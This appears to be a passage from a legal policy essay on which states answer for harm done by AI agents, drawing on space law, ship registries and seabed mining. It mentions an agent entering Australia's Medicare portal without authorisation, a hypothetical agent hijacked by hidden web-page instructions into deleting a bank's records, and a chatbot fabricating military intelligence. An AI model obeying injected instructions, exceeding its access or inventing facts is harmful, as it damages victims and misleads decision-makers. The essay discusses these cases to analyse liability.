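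The Medicare breach was simpler because OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and gave it the task. Australia therefore had only one company and one government to deal with. In the port case, E could reasonably complain to four governments, and each could blame the other three.

### Who answers for the port

| Link to the harm | State | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the company running the agent | B | The company may have only a mailbox there |
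| Nationality of the developer | A | The developer may not know what the agent was doing |
| Location of the people who control the agent | Probably B | They may work in several countries |
| Location of the servers | C | The work can move to another data center in minutes |
| Location of the user | D | The instruction was harmless |

Nationality is the easiest link to check, because company registers are usually public. The International Court of Justice relied on incorporation and registered office in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), when it held that Belgium could not bring a claim for the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company. But a company may have no staff or equipment in the state where it is incorporated, which leaves that state's inspectors with nothing to examine.

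Control is a better guide to who could have prevented the harm, although several parties could have stopped this agent. The deployer could cancel its passwords, the cloud company could shut down the server, the customer could call off the task, and the developer could cut off access if it hosted the model itself. But only the deployer decided what the agent was allowed to do and how closely anyone watched it.

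The location of the servers matters more for stopping the attack than for deciding who should pay. C's government probably did not know what the agent was doing. Once E warns C that an attack is coming from a data center on its territory, C can have the machines switched off, and *Corfu Channel* suggests it must not knowingly let the attack continue.

The right starting point is the model rule for AI agents, which would make B responsible because it covers the agents that a state's companies run. A should also be responsible if its developer broke a duty of its own, for instance by releasing the model without required tests. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends dividing responsibility according to who actually controls models, interfaces, permissions and applications. D should have to investigate a user who deliberately ordered an attack, but the customer in this case only wanted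 cheaper shipping.

Under due diligence, each of the four states would answer only for its own failure to take care. E would have to find out what each government knew and did, and might discover that all four had taken reasonable care.

### Space lawyers and the "appropriate State"

Space law has the same difficulty, since Article VI leaves supervision of private operators to "the appropriate State" without defining that term. Capurso examines three theories of what the phrase means.

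One view is that the appropriate state is the operator's state of nationality. Capurso objects that a government cannot force a company to obey while the company is working in another country, and that the law should not demand the impossible. The drafters also left out the word "nationals", which Britain had suggested.

Under another theory, the responsible state is one of the launching states, so that the state that supervises a satellite also pays for the damage it does. This is a problem when a satellite changes operators, because its launching states stay the same. The United States launched and registered the communications satellite EchoStar XXIII in 2017, and the satellite passed to British supervision two years later. Under this theory, the United States would still have had to supervise it.

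Capurso prefers a third theory, under which the appropriate state is the one where mission control is located. He imagines a bomb hidden on a spacecraft belonging to the Italian company D-Orbit. If the company refuses to bring the spacecraft down, Italian police can enter the control center and take over, but only if the center is in Italy. Responsibility would therefore move whenever control moved to another country.

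In the port case, if the company in B is only a mailbox and all its engineers work in D, this theory sensibly makes D responsible, because D's police could walk into the office and stop the agents. But many AI companies have nothing like a mission control center. An engineer can change an agent's permissions from a laptop, and colleagues in three countries may be able to do the same. A company could change which state is responsible by moving a few people.

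Capurso also underestimates what the state of nationality can do. He accepts that it can seize assets on its own territory, and if a company keeps its bank accounts and intellectual property there, this power may be enough to make it comply even when it operates abroad.

Pedrazzi thinks that both the state where the activity takes place and the company's state of nationality can be responsible for it. He thinks national space laws support this, since most of them apply on both grounds, but he acknowledges that governments may have written them broadly out of caution. Capurso replies that Article VI refers to the appropriate "State" in the singular.

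Capurso's reading of the wording may be stronger, but Pedrazzi's approach would work better for AI. If only one state can be responsible, a company has a reason to choose one with lax supervision. If both can be, a company that sets up in a second country is still supervised by the first. The two governments would duplicate some work, but they could reduce this by recognizing each other's checks.

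### Whether the developer's state answers too

Stefan-Michael Wedenig of McGill University argues that a state can be responsible under Article VI for AI software developed on its territory and used in space. He says an activity on Earth can count as a space activity if it is mainly and intentionally directed at space. In his view, only the state where the developer works can authorize and supervise the development, so that state should be responsible for it. In a 2024 conference abstract, Wedenig and Jack Wright Nelson, also of McGill, add that the developer's state is generally in the best position to control the development.

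The argument covers only AI made specifically for space. It does not cover a company that builds a general-purpose model which a satellite operator later uses to avoid collisions, because the company did not direct its work at space. Most AI agents run on general-purpose models, so if an AI treaty used the same argument, it would rarely apply to the models' developers. A treaty on agents would not need this limit, because the developer of a general-purpose model knows that customers will build agents with it.

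A better reason to limit the responsibility of the developer's state is that a developer can test a model and suspend a customer's account, but it cannot check every password that a customer gives an agent. If the developer's state had to answer for everything anyone did with the model, the deployer's state would also have less reason to supervise. The developer's state should answer for whether the developer meets its own duties, and the deployer's state for how its company used the model. Wedenig notes in a footnote that engineers in different countries may work on the same software, which makes it harder to identify the developer's state. A treaty could define it as the state where the developer decides whether to release or run a model.

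### Open registries and false flags at sea

Shipping shows what happens when a business can choose which state is responsible for it. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly, and that state must regulate its safety, crew and equipment. In 1922, two American passenger liners moved to Panama's register, partly so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Shipowners later registered ships in Panama and Liberia to cut taxes and wages. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. Private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries.

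The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define it. In the *Saiga* case (1999), Guinea argued that it could ignore a tanker's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because there was no such link. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument, holding that the requirement was meant to make flag states carry out their duties better and that other states could not use it to challenge a registration. A 1986 UN convention would have made flag states require a real national stake in a ship's ownership or crew, but too few states joined for it to enter into force.

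An open registry can be well run. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have good inspection records in European ports, because shipowners lose money when ports detain their ships and will leave a registry whose flag attracts inspectors. A small state can therefore run a decent registry if other states make poor supervision expensive.

Since Western countries imposed sanctions on Russian oil, many old tankers have falsely claimed national flags, and some carry certificates from websites posing as the registries of small states. In December 2025, the United States seized the *Skipper*, a tanker off Venezuela that was flying the flag of Guyana, though Guyana said the ship was not on its register. Any navy may board a ship that it suspects of having no nationality, but no flag state is responsible for the damage such a ship does. An AI agent could similarly carry an invented identifier if websites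 did not check its signature.

### Satellite filings by Tonga and Rwanda

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites need. Only governments can file with it, and early filings generally get priority. In the late 1980s, Tonga applied for sixteen positions in the geostationary orbit, far more than it could use. After the satellite organization Intelsat protested, Tonga settled for six and rented positions to foreign operators, including Rimsat, an American company that used Russian satellites.

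Rwanda went much further in September 2021, when it filed for more than 300,000 satellites in two constellations. That is about thirty times the number in orbit in 2025. E-Space, the company of the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler, was behind one of the two. Nobody has to build all the satellites in a filing, and operators often ask for more than they need to reserve frequencies.

Satellite filings made through Tonga and Rwanda are sometimes called flags of convenience, but they are weak evidence that companies are escaping safety rules. The two countries offered companies a place in the queue for radio frequencies. E-Space still needed a permit from New Zealand to launch its first test satellites there. An operator also needs permission to sell its service in each country. In 2020, the Texas company AST asked American regulators for access to the US market for a constellation that Papua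 New Guinea had authorized. American officials still examined the risk, and NASA objected that the satellites might collide with others.

Swarm's launch from India is a clearer case of evasion, but Swarm remained an American company and the FCC could still fine it. SpaceX, by far the largest satellite operator, uses American licenses. The evidence so far shows that companies shop for frequencies and occasionally evade a safety decision, but have not generally moved to countries with weak licensing. This could change if the strictest countries made their licenses much more expensive.

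### Seabed mining and sponsors "of convenience"

The law on seabed mining is meant to prevent the problem by taking into account who controls a company as well as where it is registered. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the seabed beyond national waters, and a private company needs both a contract with the Authority and a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, proposed seeking a legal opinion because it was worried about what it might owe if a company it sponsored caused damage.

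ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on deep seabed mining, treats a sponsoring state's duty as one of due diligence. Under the opinion, a company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or that state's nationals effectively control the company, from that other state too. No state has to sponsor a company, but one that does also has duties of its own, such as ensuring that victims of pollution can seek compensation under its legal system.

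The tribunal's seabed chamber did not give Nauru a lower general standard for poor countries. It warned that companies from rich countries might otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls", and that sponsors "of convenience" would then undermine protection of the sea. The chamber did allow some differences between states. For example, the precautions required of a state can depend on its scientific knowledge and technical capability.

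The Metals Company, a Canadian business, looks much like the company the chamber had in mind. It explores the Pacific seabed through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. Canada sponsors neither, because in practice the Authority has looked mainly at which state has legal power over the subsidiary, whoever owns it. That makes the control test much weaker than it sounds. But the company also had a reason unrelated to weak rules for choosing these sponsors. The convention reserves large areas of seabed for developing countries, and a Canadian subsidiary could not have claimed them by itself.

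In 2025, The Metals Company sought permission to mine through the United States, which has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. The chamber had not discussed this route. A 1980 statute lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters, as NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* explains. After President Trump ordered officials in April to encourage this mining, the company applied through an American subsidiary for many of the areas it was already exploring under its contracts with the Authority.

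The United States has since sped up the process. A rule that NOAA finalized in January 2026 merges the exploration and commercial mining reviews and reduces environmental oversight, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). On 30 September, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the company's exploration application without releasing the documents for public review (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). As of 9 November, the company expected a decision on its license and permit by mid-December, according to a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

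The Authority has struggled to respond. In July 2025 it began an inquiry into whether the company was still meeting its contracts, and the two subsidiaries took the Authority to the tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings before the seabed chamber. On 18 July 2026, the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair process. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the Authority's council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's contract by five years that month, after finding that it met the criteria for renewal. The company can therefore pursue an American permit without giving up its place in the international system. The council again failed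 to finish the rules for commercial mining, which the Authority has been working on since 2014.

Other companies are following. Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. has also passed an early stage of the American review.

An American mining license does not necessarily free the United States from responsibility. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that general international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects in advance. On this view, leaving the international system "concentrates" responsibility on the licensing state, since there is no longer an international regulator to share it. This legal argument does not depend on when licensing begins, but the paper is premature in saying that the United States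 has already begun to license commercial mining. NOAA listed no commercial permits in July, and the company was still waiting in November.

The case suggests that large, rich states can also serve as flags of convenience. Nauru and Tonga had joined the treaty, while the company's alternative, the United States, the world's largest economy, had not. An AI treaty without the United States would have the same gap, and companies would not have to move to use it, because many of the leading developers are already American.

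### Whether AI companies would move

A frontier developer is harder to relocate than a ship. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, as much electricity as a city uses, and years of construction. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and few countries have enough spare power. Researchers may not want to leave San Francisco or London, and their employers would struggle to replace them.

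The need to keep customers also limits companies' ability to escape regulation by moving. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave. Moving its head office to a lenient country would not have exempted OpenAI, because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in the EU.

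Companies can still move computing to a country whose government offers enough money and electricity. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. They needed Washington's consent to export the chips, so the United States had influence over the project even though it was abroad. The host government of such a site also has influence over the company because it controls the electricity.

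A company can change where it is incorporated much more easily than where it operates. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 without moving a factory. A developer could keep its laboratory in California and have a foreign subsidiary legally own the agents. Renting computing power requires little more than an account and a payment card, and anyone can download an open-weight model. A small deployer could therefore choose its home state almost as freely as a shipowner chooses a flag.

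The founders of the agent company Manus built the business in China, then moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut jobs in China. The company more likely moved for access to American investors and technology than for weaker safety rules. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. A company's original home state may therefore keep some power over it after it leaves.

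Relocation to avoid regulation is therefore a smaller danger for frontier models than for the agents that other companies build on them. Licensing the large developers, who have the most to lose by moving, would reduce the danger, because they could refuse to serve deployers from countries that don't supervise them. Deployers could still use open-weight models.

### Data embassies

Some governments want to separate where computing happens from which country's law applies to it. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement between the two countries. The site is treated much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. The copies are meant to let the Estonian government keep working if an invasion or cyberattack destroys its computers at home.

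Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run a data center for its own use under its own law. A private operator could run one under the law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A Saudi provider could host customers' data under a foreign country's law, with Saudi courts helping to enforce that country's orders. The proposal is meant to attract foreign customers who do not want Saudi law to govern their data.

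If the servers in the port case were in such a hub, C might have no right to inspect them. The foreign government with legal authority over them could be thousands of kilometers away. Each government might then be able to say that supervision was the other's job, much as a flag state and a shipowner's state can.

The agreement between the two governments could also make responsibility clearer by stating that the country whose law applies must license and supervise the agents running in the hub. E would then know which government to complain to. The host should keep the power to disconnect a server during an attack, because it controls the building and the electricity supply, and waiting for a foreign court could take days. Estonia's arrangement is a poor precedent for giving up that power, since it protects one government's own records, not other people's agents.

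### Making several states answer

When there are several launching states, space law makes each of them liable for all the damage. The injured state can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the launching states can then divide the cost among themselves. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to A, B, C and D, so E would not have to work out which government was most to blame.

This would be too harsh on C and D. Launching states are few and each knows that a launch is taking place, whereas a country with a large data center industry would become liable for thousands of agents it knew nothing about, and would probably refuse to join. It would be fairer to make B fully responsible, add A if its developer had broken a duty, and hold C and D to due diligence. If A and B were both responsible, E could claim the full amount from either.

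A genuine-link test would address the problem of mailbox companies. Before licensing a deployer, a state could be required to show that someone within its territory can stop the agents, that inspectors can read the logs there, and that the company has assets or insurance there. The *Saiga* case shows why failing the test must have a consequence. If a state licenses a company without these links, the treaty should make the state from which people run the agents responsible as well. The seabed rule that both the state of nationality and the state of effective control must sponsor a company is a good model, provided "control" means control of the business and not just registration.

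The test would not work against an operator who hides where its staff are. Punishing a company merely for employing people remotely would also be unfair, so the links should concern its power to stop agents and pay for damage, not the size of its office.

### Inspection by receiving states

Port states found a way to act against substandard ships without waiting for flag states. In March 1978, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious defects. The authorities publish each flag's record and inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor one. They also apply the standards to ships whose flag state never accepted them.

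The nearest equivalent for AI is to inspect a company before it offers agents in the country, and Australia's planned regulator would do something similar. Countries could share their findings, so a small state would not need its own laboratory to test every model. They could also publish a list of the home states whose companies failed most often, and check companies from those states more closely.

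States can inspect foreign ships when they dock, but an agent can break into a port's computers without stopping for inspection. Services Australia had no chance to inspect the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Websites could turn away agents that lack a valid signature, but an agent looking for a weakness may present itself as an ordinary visitor. Inspection therefore gives receiving states power over foreign companies that want customers there, but very little over anyone else.

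### Market access for certified jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions instead of companies. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each state's regulator enforced them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. A developer that moved to a lenient country would therefore lose its customers in participating states and could lose its supplies from them.

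Similar pressure has worked in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from 2022 to 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it. Banks treat grey-listed countries as riskier, so being listed costs a country money even though nobody is banned from trading with it.

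The ban on imports would be much harder to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether a supplier used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes or plan its delivery. Starting with AI services would be more practical, because the importing country's regulator can identify them.

No International AI Organization exists yet. An American rule of January 2025 came closest to the proposal's chip controls. It sorted countries into three tiers, mainly by their security relationship with Washington rather than by how well they supervised AI, and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. The EU and Australia make market access depend on what the company does, regardless of its home state's regulator.

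The EU certifies jurisdictions for data protection, and personal data can move freely to any country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. After each of the two court rulings against data transfers to the United States, the Commission negotiated a replacement arrangement, because European businesses relied so heavily on American services that few people wanted a lasting break.

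An AI certifier would face the same pressure. It could exclude a small state that offered itself as a haven for agents, because few customers would miss that state's companies. Refusing to certify the United States, however, would mean asking members to give up many of the leading models. Certification is therefore a promising way to stop AI companies from moving to lenient small states, but it is unlikely to force a rule on the United States, where most of them already are.

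## Whether injured states can obtain payment or compliance

Even if a treaty settles which state is responsible for an agent, the injured state still has to get that state to pay or change its conduct. A state has only once made a formal claim for damage from a space object and received money for it, after a Soviet satellite fell on Canada in 1978.

### The Cosmos 954 claim

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, in September 1977. It began to behave abnormally within weeks, according to *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982). On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, reproduced on the Japanese space agency JAXA's page *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada said that all but two of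 the recovered fragments were radioactive and that some were radioactive enough to kill.

The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. When a Canadian official asked the Soviet ambassador about the reactor that day, he replied that any surviving parts might land near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that pollution would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists. Canada declined and asked for answers to its questions. The Soviet Union gave partial answers in March and fuller ones at the end of May.

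The Canadian military and the country's nuclear regulator searched for debris and cleaned it up until October, which cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only its extra spending and left out the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. The claim also left out interest and the estimated $3 million the United States had spent on helping.

Canada relied mainly on the Liability Convention, under which the launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground. The debris had landed in a largely empty region, so Canada argued that contamination that made land unfit for use was damage to property. It also argued that the Soviet Union should pay for the search, because international law required Canada to limit the harm. Canada also cited Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. Finally, it argued that under general international law, absolute liability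 applied to all highly dangerous activities, and that "the mere fact of the trespass" had violated its sovereignty.

Schwartz and Berlin thought the trespass argument "extremely weak". They knew of no ruling that a state owed compensation for debris that landed by accident and did no material harm. When the American space station Skylab came down over Australia in 1979, NASA's chief lawyer promised that the United States would pay for any damage, but nobody reported any and Australia made no claim. They also thought the Liability Convention would have ruled out a claim for trespass alone, even if general law had allowed one.

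Canada's statement of claim is dated 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash. The two governments met three times in 1980, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. That was about half the claim and just over a fifth of what the operation had cost Canada.

The agreement, which is also in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, settles "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite in three short articles. It does not mention the Liability Convention or state that the Soviet Union was liable. It therefore left almost all the legal questions open, including whether cleaning up empty land counts as damage, whether an accidental entry violates sovereignty, and whether the Soviet Union should have given a warning. Still, the case is fairly good evidence that a superpower will pay a modest sum to end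 a dispute.

### The claims procedure

A state makes a claim under the Liability Convention through diplomatic channels and generally has one year to do so. If it does not know about the damage or cannot identify the launching state, the year starts when it finds out, or when it should have found out with reasonable diligence. It must claim in time even if it does not yet know the full extent of the damage, but it can revise the claim later.

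If negotiations fail for a year, either state can demand a claims commission. Each state appoints one member, and the two states choose the chair together. If they cannot agree within four months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the chair within another two months. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then decide the case alone. The commission normally has a year to rule, and must publish its decision. Unless both states have agreed to be bound, the decision is only a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. A state that took the full time allowed at every stage would get this recommendation about three and a half years after the damage.

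No state has formed a claims commission. Canada settled before it needed one. Neither the United States nor Russia made a claim after an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009. In November 2024, NASA agreed to pay a Florida family and its insurer about $44,000 after debris from the International Space Station hit the family's house. That payment fell outside the convention, which does not cover a state's own nationals. The family's lawyers argued that NASA should be strictly liable, as it would have been to foreigners, but NASA settled without a ruling on that argument.

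### Starship debris in the Caribbean

Debris from the Starship explosion of January 2025 damaged a car on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. Nine days later, local officials and British air accident investigators met SpaceX to plan how to recover the debris. *Eye on the Sky*, in Times of the Islands, complains that officials have told residents little since then. In March, pieces of the next Starship fell near Ragged Island in the Bahamas.

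Before the next launch, a British minister wrote to the US State Department. According to ProPublica, he asked it to consider moving the launch site or changing the rocket's path, or at least choosing a safer time. He also asked for more information about safety measures and enough warning to tell the public. The FAA approved the launch the day after the letter, subject to finishing its investigation of the previous explosion. It enlarged the area closed to aircraft and said the launch would avoid the busiest hours for flights, but the rocket would still pass over the region. The islands' main airport had to close during the launch window.

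Britain is not known to have claimed compensation under the convention, and the one-year deadline to claim for the January debris has probably passed. Britain may not have thought a damaged car and some beach litter were worth a formal claim against an ally.

SpaceX promised The Bahamas that it would cover the full cost of removing the Starship debris and assessing its environmental effects, according to Eyewitness News' *Debris from SpaceX Starship Found in The Bahamas*. The government said it would carry out its own tests, although SpaceX had assured it that the debris was not toxic (Government of The Bahamas, 2025). The United States' liability may have encouraged SpaceX to pay, but the company also wanted to keep its agreement to land Falcon 9 boosters in Bahamian waters.

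### Mexico's dispute with SpaceX

Mexico has complained for longer and asked for more. In June 2025 a Starship exploded on a test stand in Texas, near the border. Space.com's *Mexico threatens lawsuit against SpaceX over Starship explosion 'contamination'* reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum then threatened to sue SpaceX over contamination. More debris reached Playa Bagdad, a Mexican beach near the launch site, after a flight on 13 November 2026.

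Mexico's foreign ministry said in January 2026 that the United States was liable for damage under the Outer Space Treaty, according to YAC News' *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026). Researchers at Mexico's Ibero-American University, quoted in Cuarto Poder's *Buscan exigir a EUA reparar daños por basura espacial*, say the country can use the Liability Convention and ask for a claims commission. But no formal claim is public. President Sheinbaum has instead asked the United States for talks on the use of Mexican airspace and, "if necessary, the relocation of the launch site" (Reuters' *Mexico seeking talks with US on SpaceX airspace use* (2026)).

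A lack of public evidence may be part of the reason. SpaceX has questioned whether the debris came from its operations, according to El Universal's *SpaceX responde a México por presuntos restos de Starship en playas* (2026), and says that independent tests, which it has not published, found its materials harmless. Mexico finished its own study of the debris in July 2025 but has not published it either. Fishermen and a local conservation group blame the launches for lost fish and dead dolphins, but YAC News found no published study that measures the ecological damage. Mexico could more easily claim the cost of clearing the beach, as Canada did.

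Xinhua's *Mexico mulls rules to clean up post-launch debris* (2026) reports that Mexico is also drafting guidelines that would make space companies monitor their launches and remove any debris that lands in Mexico. Mexico has some bargaining power because, according to YAC News, the FAA approved new Starship return routes on the assumption that Mexico would close its airspace for them. Mexico would have this power even without the space treaties, because it controls airspace that SpaceX needs.

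### What an injured state must prove

An AI agent usually leaves less evidence than a rocket. Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, but most of the other problems would remain:

| What the injured state must prove | Who usually holds the evidence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent did it | The victim, if it noticed | Still required |
| Whose agent it was | The developer, deployer or cloud company | Still required |
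| What damage resulted | The victim, but the company's logs may show what the agent copied | Still required |
| The company or its government was at fault | The company and its government | Not required |

Canada could identify the satellite because one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it and a Soviet representative admitted at the UN that the debris was Soviet. Australia also relied on an admission, because OpenAI told it whose agent had entered the Medicare portal. A company that expected its government to face a large claim might be less willing to disclose this. A treaty could therefore presume that an agent belonged to a company if the agent's traffic came from the company's accounts or servers, and let the home state use the logs to disprove this.

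Even a government that regulates the company may not share what it knows. Two weeks after the January 2025 explosion, SpaceX gave the FAA a report that used videos from cruise passengers and a Club Med resort to track the falling debris. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted copy for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. The FAA would not release information showing where the debris fell, which a foreign claimant would most want to know. An AI treaty should oblige the home state to hand over the relevant logs within a fixed time, with protection for trade secrets. If the state refused, a commission could assume that the logs supported the claim.

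Claims that still depend on fault need a standard for judging it. In *Space Liability* (Bratu, Makapela and colleagues), Gabriele Redigonda suggests that voluntary guidelines could become the measure of a state's care in space. Developers' published safety frameworks could serve the same purpose for AI. An injured state would then only need to show that a company had departed from its own framework, but companies might respond by promising less.

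Strict liability also creates a problem when somebody hijacks an agent. Suppose an American company's agent reads a web page on which a criminal has hidden instructions, and then deletes a Brazilian bank's records. The Liability Convention has no exception for interference by third parties, so a rule copied from it would make the United States pay for the criminal's act. This is hard on the United States, which had little chance to prevent the attack, but the bank had even less. The United States should pay and then try to recover the money from the company, if its safeguards were poor, or from the criminal.

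### Putting a price on access to data

If an agent shuts down a factory, accountants can estimate the lost production. The harm from the Medicare breach is harder to value because the agent saw file names and internal program files but apparently destroyed nothing.

Canada's method would let Australia claim at least part of its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigating the breach and repairing the portal cost A$2 million, including A$1.4 million in pay for staff who would have been working anyway. Australia could claim the remaining A$600,000, spent on contractors, overtime and new equipment. Canada also argued that the Soviet Union had made the consequences worse by failing to warn it. Australia could similarly claim any extra costs caused by the twelve weeks that passed before OpenAI's email, such as the cost of reconstructing records that the agency no longer kept.

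This would not compensate Australia for the intrusion itself. States have occasionally paid for such a wrong. After the US Coast Guard sank the Canadian rum-running ship *I'm Alone* in 1929, two commissioners recommended that the United States apologize to Canada and pay it $25,000 for the wrong, separately from compensation for the crew. France apologized to New Zealand and paid it $7 million after French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985. Both governments had acted deliberately, so neither case supports a large payment for an accident.

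Copied data can have a value even when the original is untouched. If an agent takes a drug company's unpublished trial results, a court can ask what a competitor would have paid for them. For medical records, the cost of notifying patients and protecting them from fraud is a reasonable minimum estimate of their value, although it leaves out the loss of privacy. Data about a country's defenses may have no market price.

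A treaty could set a fixed payment for each unauthorized entry into a government system and increase it for each day the company delayed notification. The amount would be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody would have to calculate the value of a list of file names. Remedies that cost little may matter more to the victim. The company should delete what its agent copied, prove that it has done so, and give the victim the full record of the intrusion.

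### Courts, countermeasures and pressure

International courts can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, so Australia could not bring a case there without American agreement or a treaty that provided for it. A state that wins may still not be paid quickly. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the court ordered Albania in 1949 to compensate Britain for damage caused by mines, and Albania did not pay until the 1990s. An AI treaty should at least make its commission's decisions binding, since a losing government could easily ignore a recommendation.

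An injured state can also take countermeasures, temporarily not honoring an obligation it owes to the responsible state. In 1978, an arbitration tribunal accepted a United States plan to stop some Air France flights to Los Angeles in response to French restrictions on Pan Am flights. Countermeasures must be proportionate, cannot involve force, and must aim to make the other state comply rather than punish it. The injured state must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

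Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has broken international law. Under a due diligence standard, Australia could not use them if the United States had taken reasonable care. Direct responsibility would allow them after every violation by a licensed company's agent, which would give the injured state more power but also more opportunities to start a dispute over a minor accident. A treaty could require states to try the claims procedure before using countermeasures, except in an emergency.

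If an agent on servers abroad were disabling Australian hospitals and the host government did not respond, Australia might break into the servers to stop it and plead necessity, a defense that does not depend on any breach by the host state. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger that cannot be averted any other way. An intrusion like the one at Services Australia would fall far short of that standard.

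Market restrictions are often easier to use. A government can exclude a company that refuses to pay or to repair its safeguards, if trade agreements allow it. The Bahamas suspended Falcon 9 landings in 2025 while it examined the environmental risk. But restrictions hurt the government's own people if they rely on the service, and losing a small country's market may not be enough to make the company comply. Diplomatic pressure is less disruptive. A larger safety zone and a quieter launch time followed the British letter, but the FAA may have already planned these changes, and Britain did not get the rocket moved.

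### When an accident looks like an attack

These remedies assume that the injured government knows it has suffered an accident. Australia had time to find out, but in the Lowy Institute article, Cory Alpert warns that leaders in a crisis might have only minutes to decide whether and how to respond to an intrusion. He cites a report that in September 2026 American forces prepared to intercept a ship they believed was carrying Chinese nuclear weapon components. A chatbot had fabricated the intelligence. The mistake arose in a government's own analysis, not from a foreign AI agent's intrusion, but it shows how an AI mistake can reach military commanders before anyone checks it.

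A 72-hour deadline is much too long when an agent has entered a missile-warning network. The home state would need a contact who could confirm within minutes that the agent belonged to one of its companies, and order the company to stop it. The injured state might suspect a lie, so it would help if its own experts could check the agent's signature and watch the shutdown.

Direct responsibility could increase the risk of armed conflict if a treaty treats an agent's conduct as the state's own for every purpose. A destructive accident might then legally count as an armed attack by that state, and the injured state could claim a right to use force in self-defense. The treaty should state that attribution under it applies only to compensation and other civil remedies, and never by itself justifies force.

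### What governments are proposing

None of the main international proposals made public by early December 2026 would make states responsible for their companies' agents. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure would help a country in Australia's position, but the published plan does not include state responsibility or a claims procedure.

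Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The framework could include a rule on state responsibility, but he did not propose one, and a year is very little time to negotiate such a rule.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

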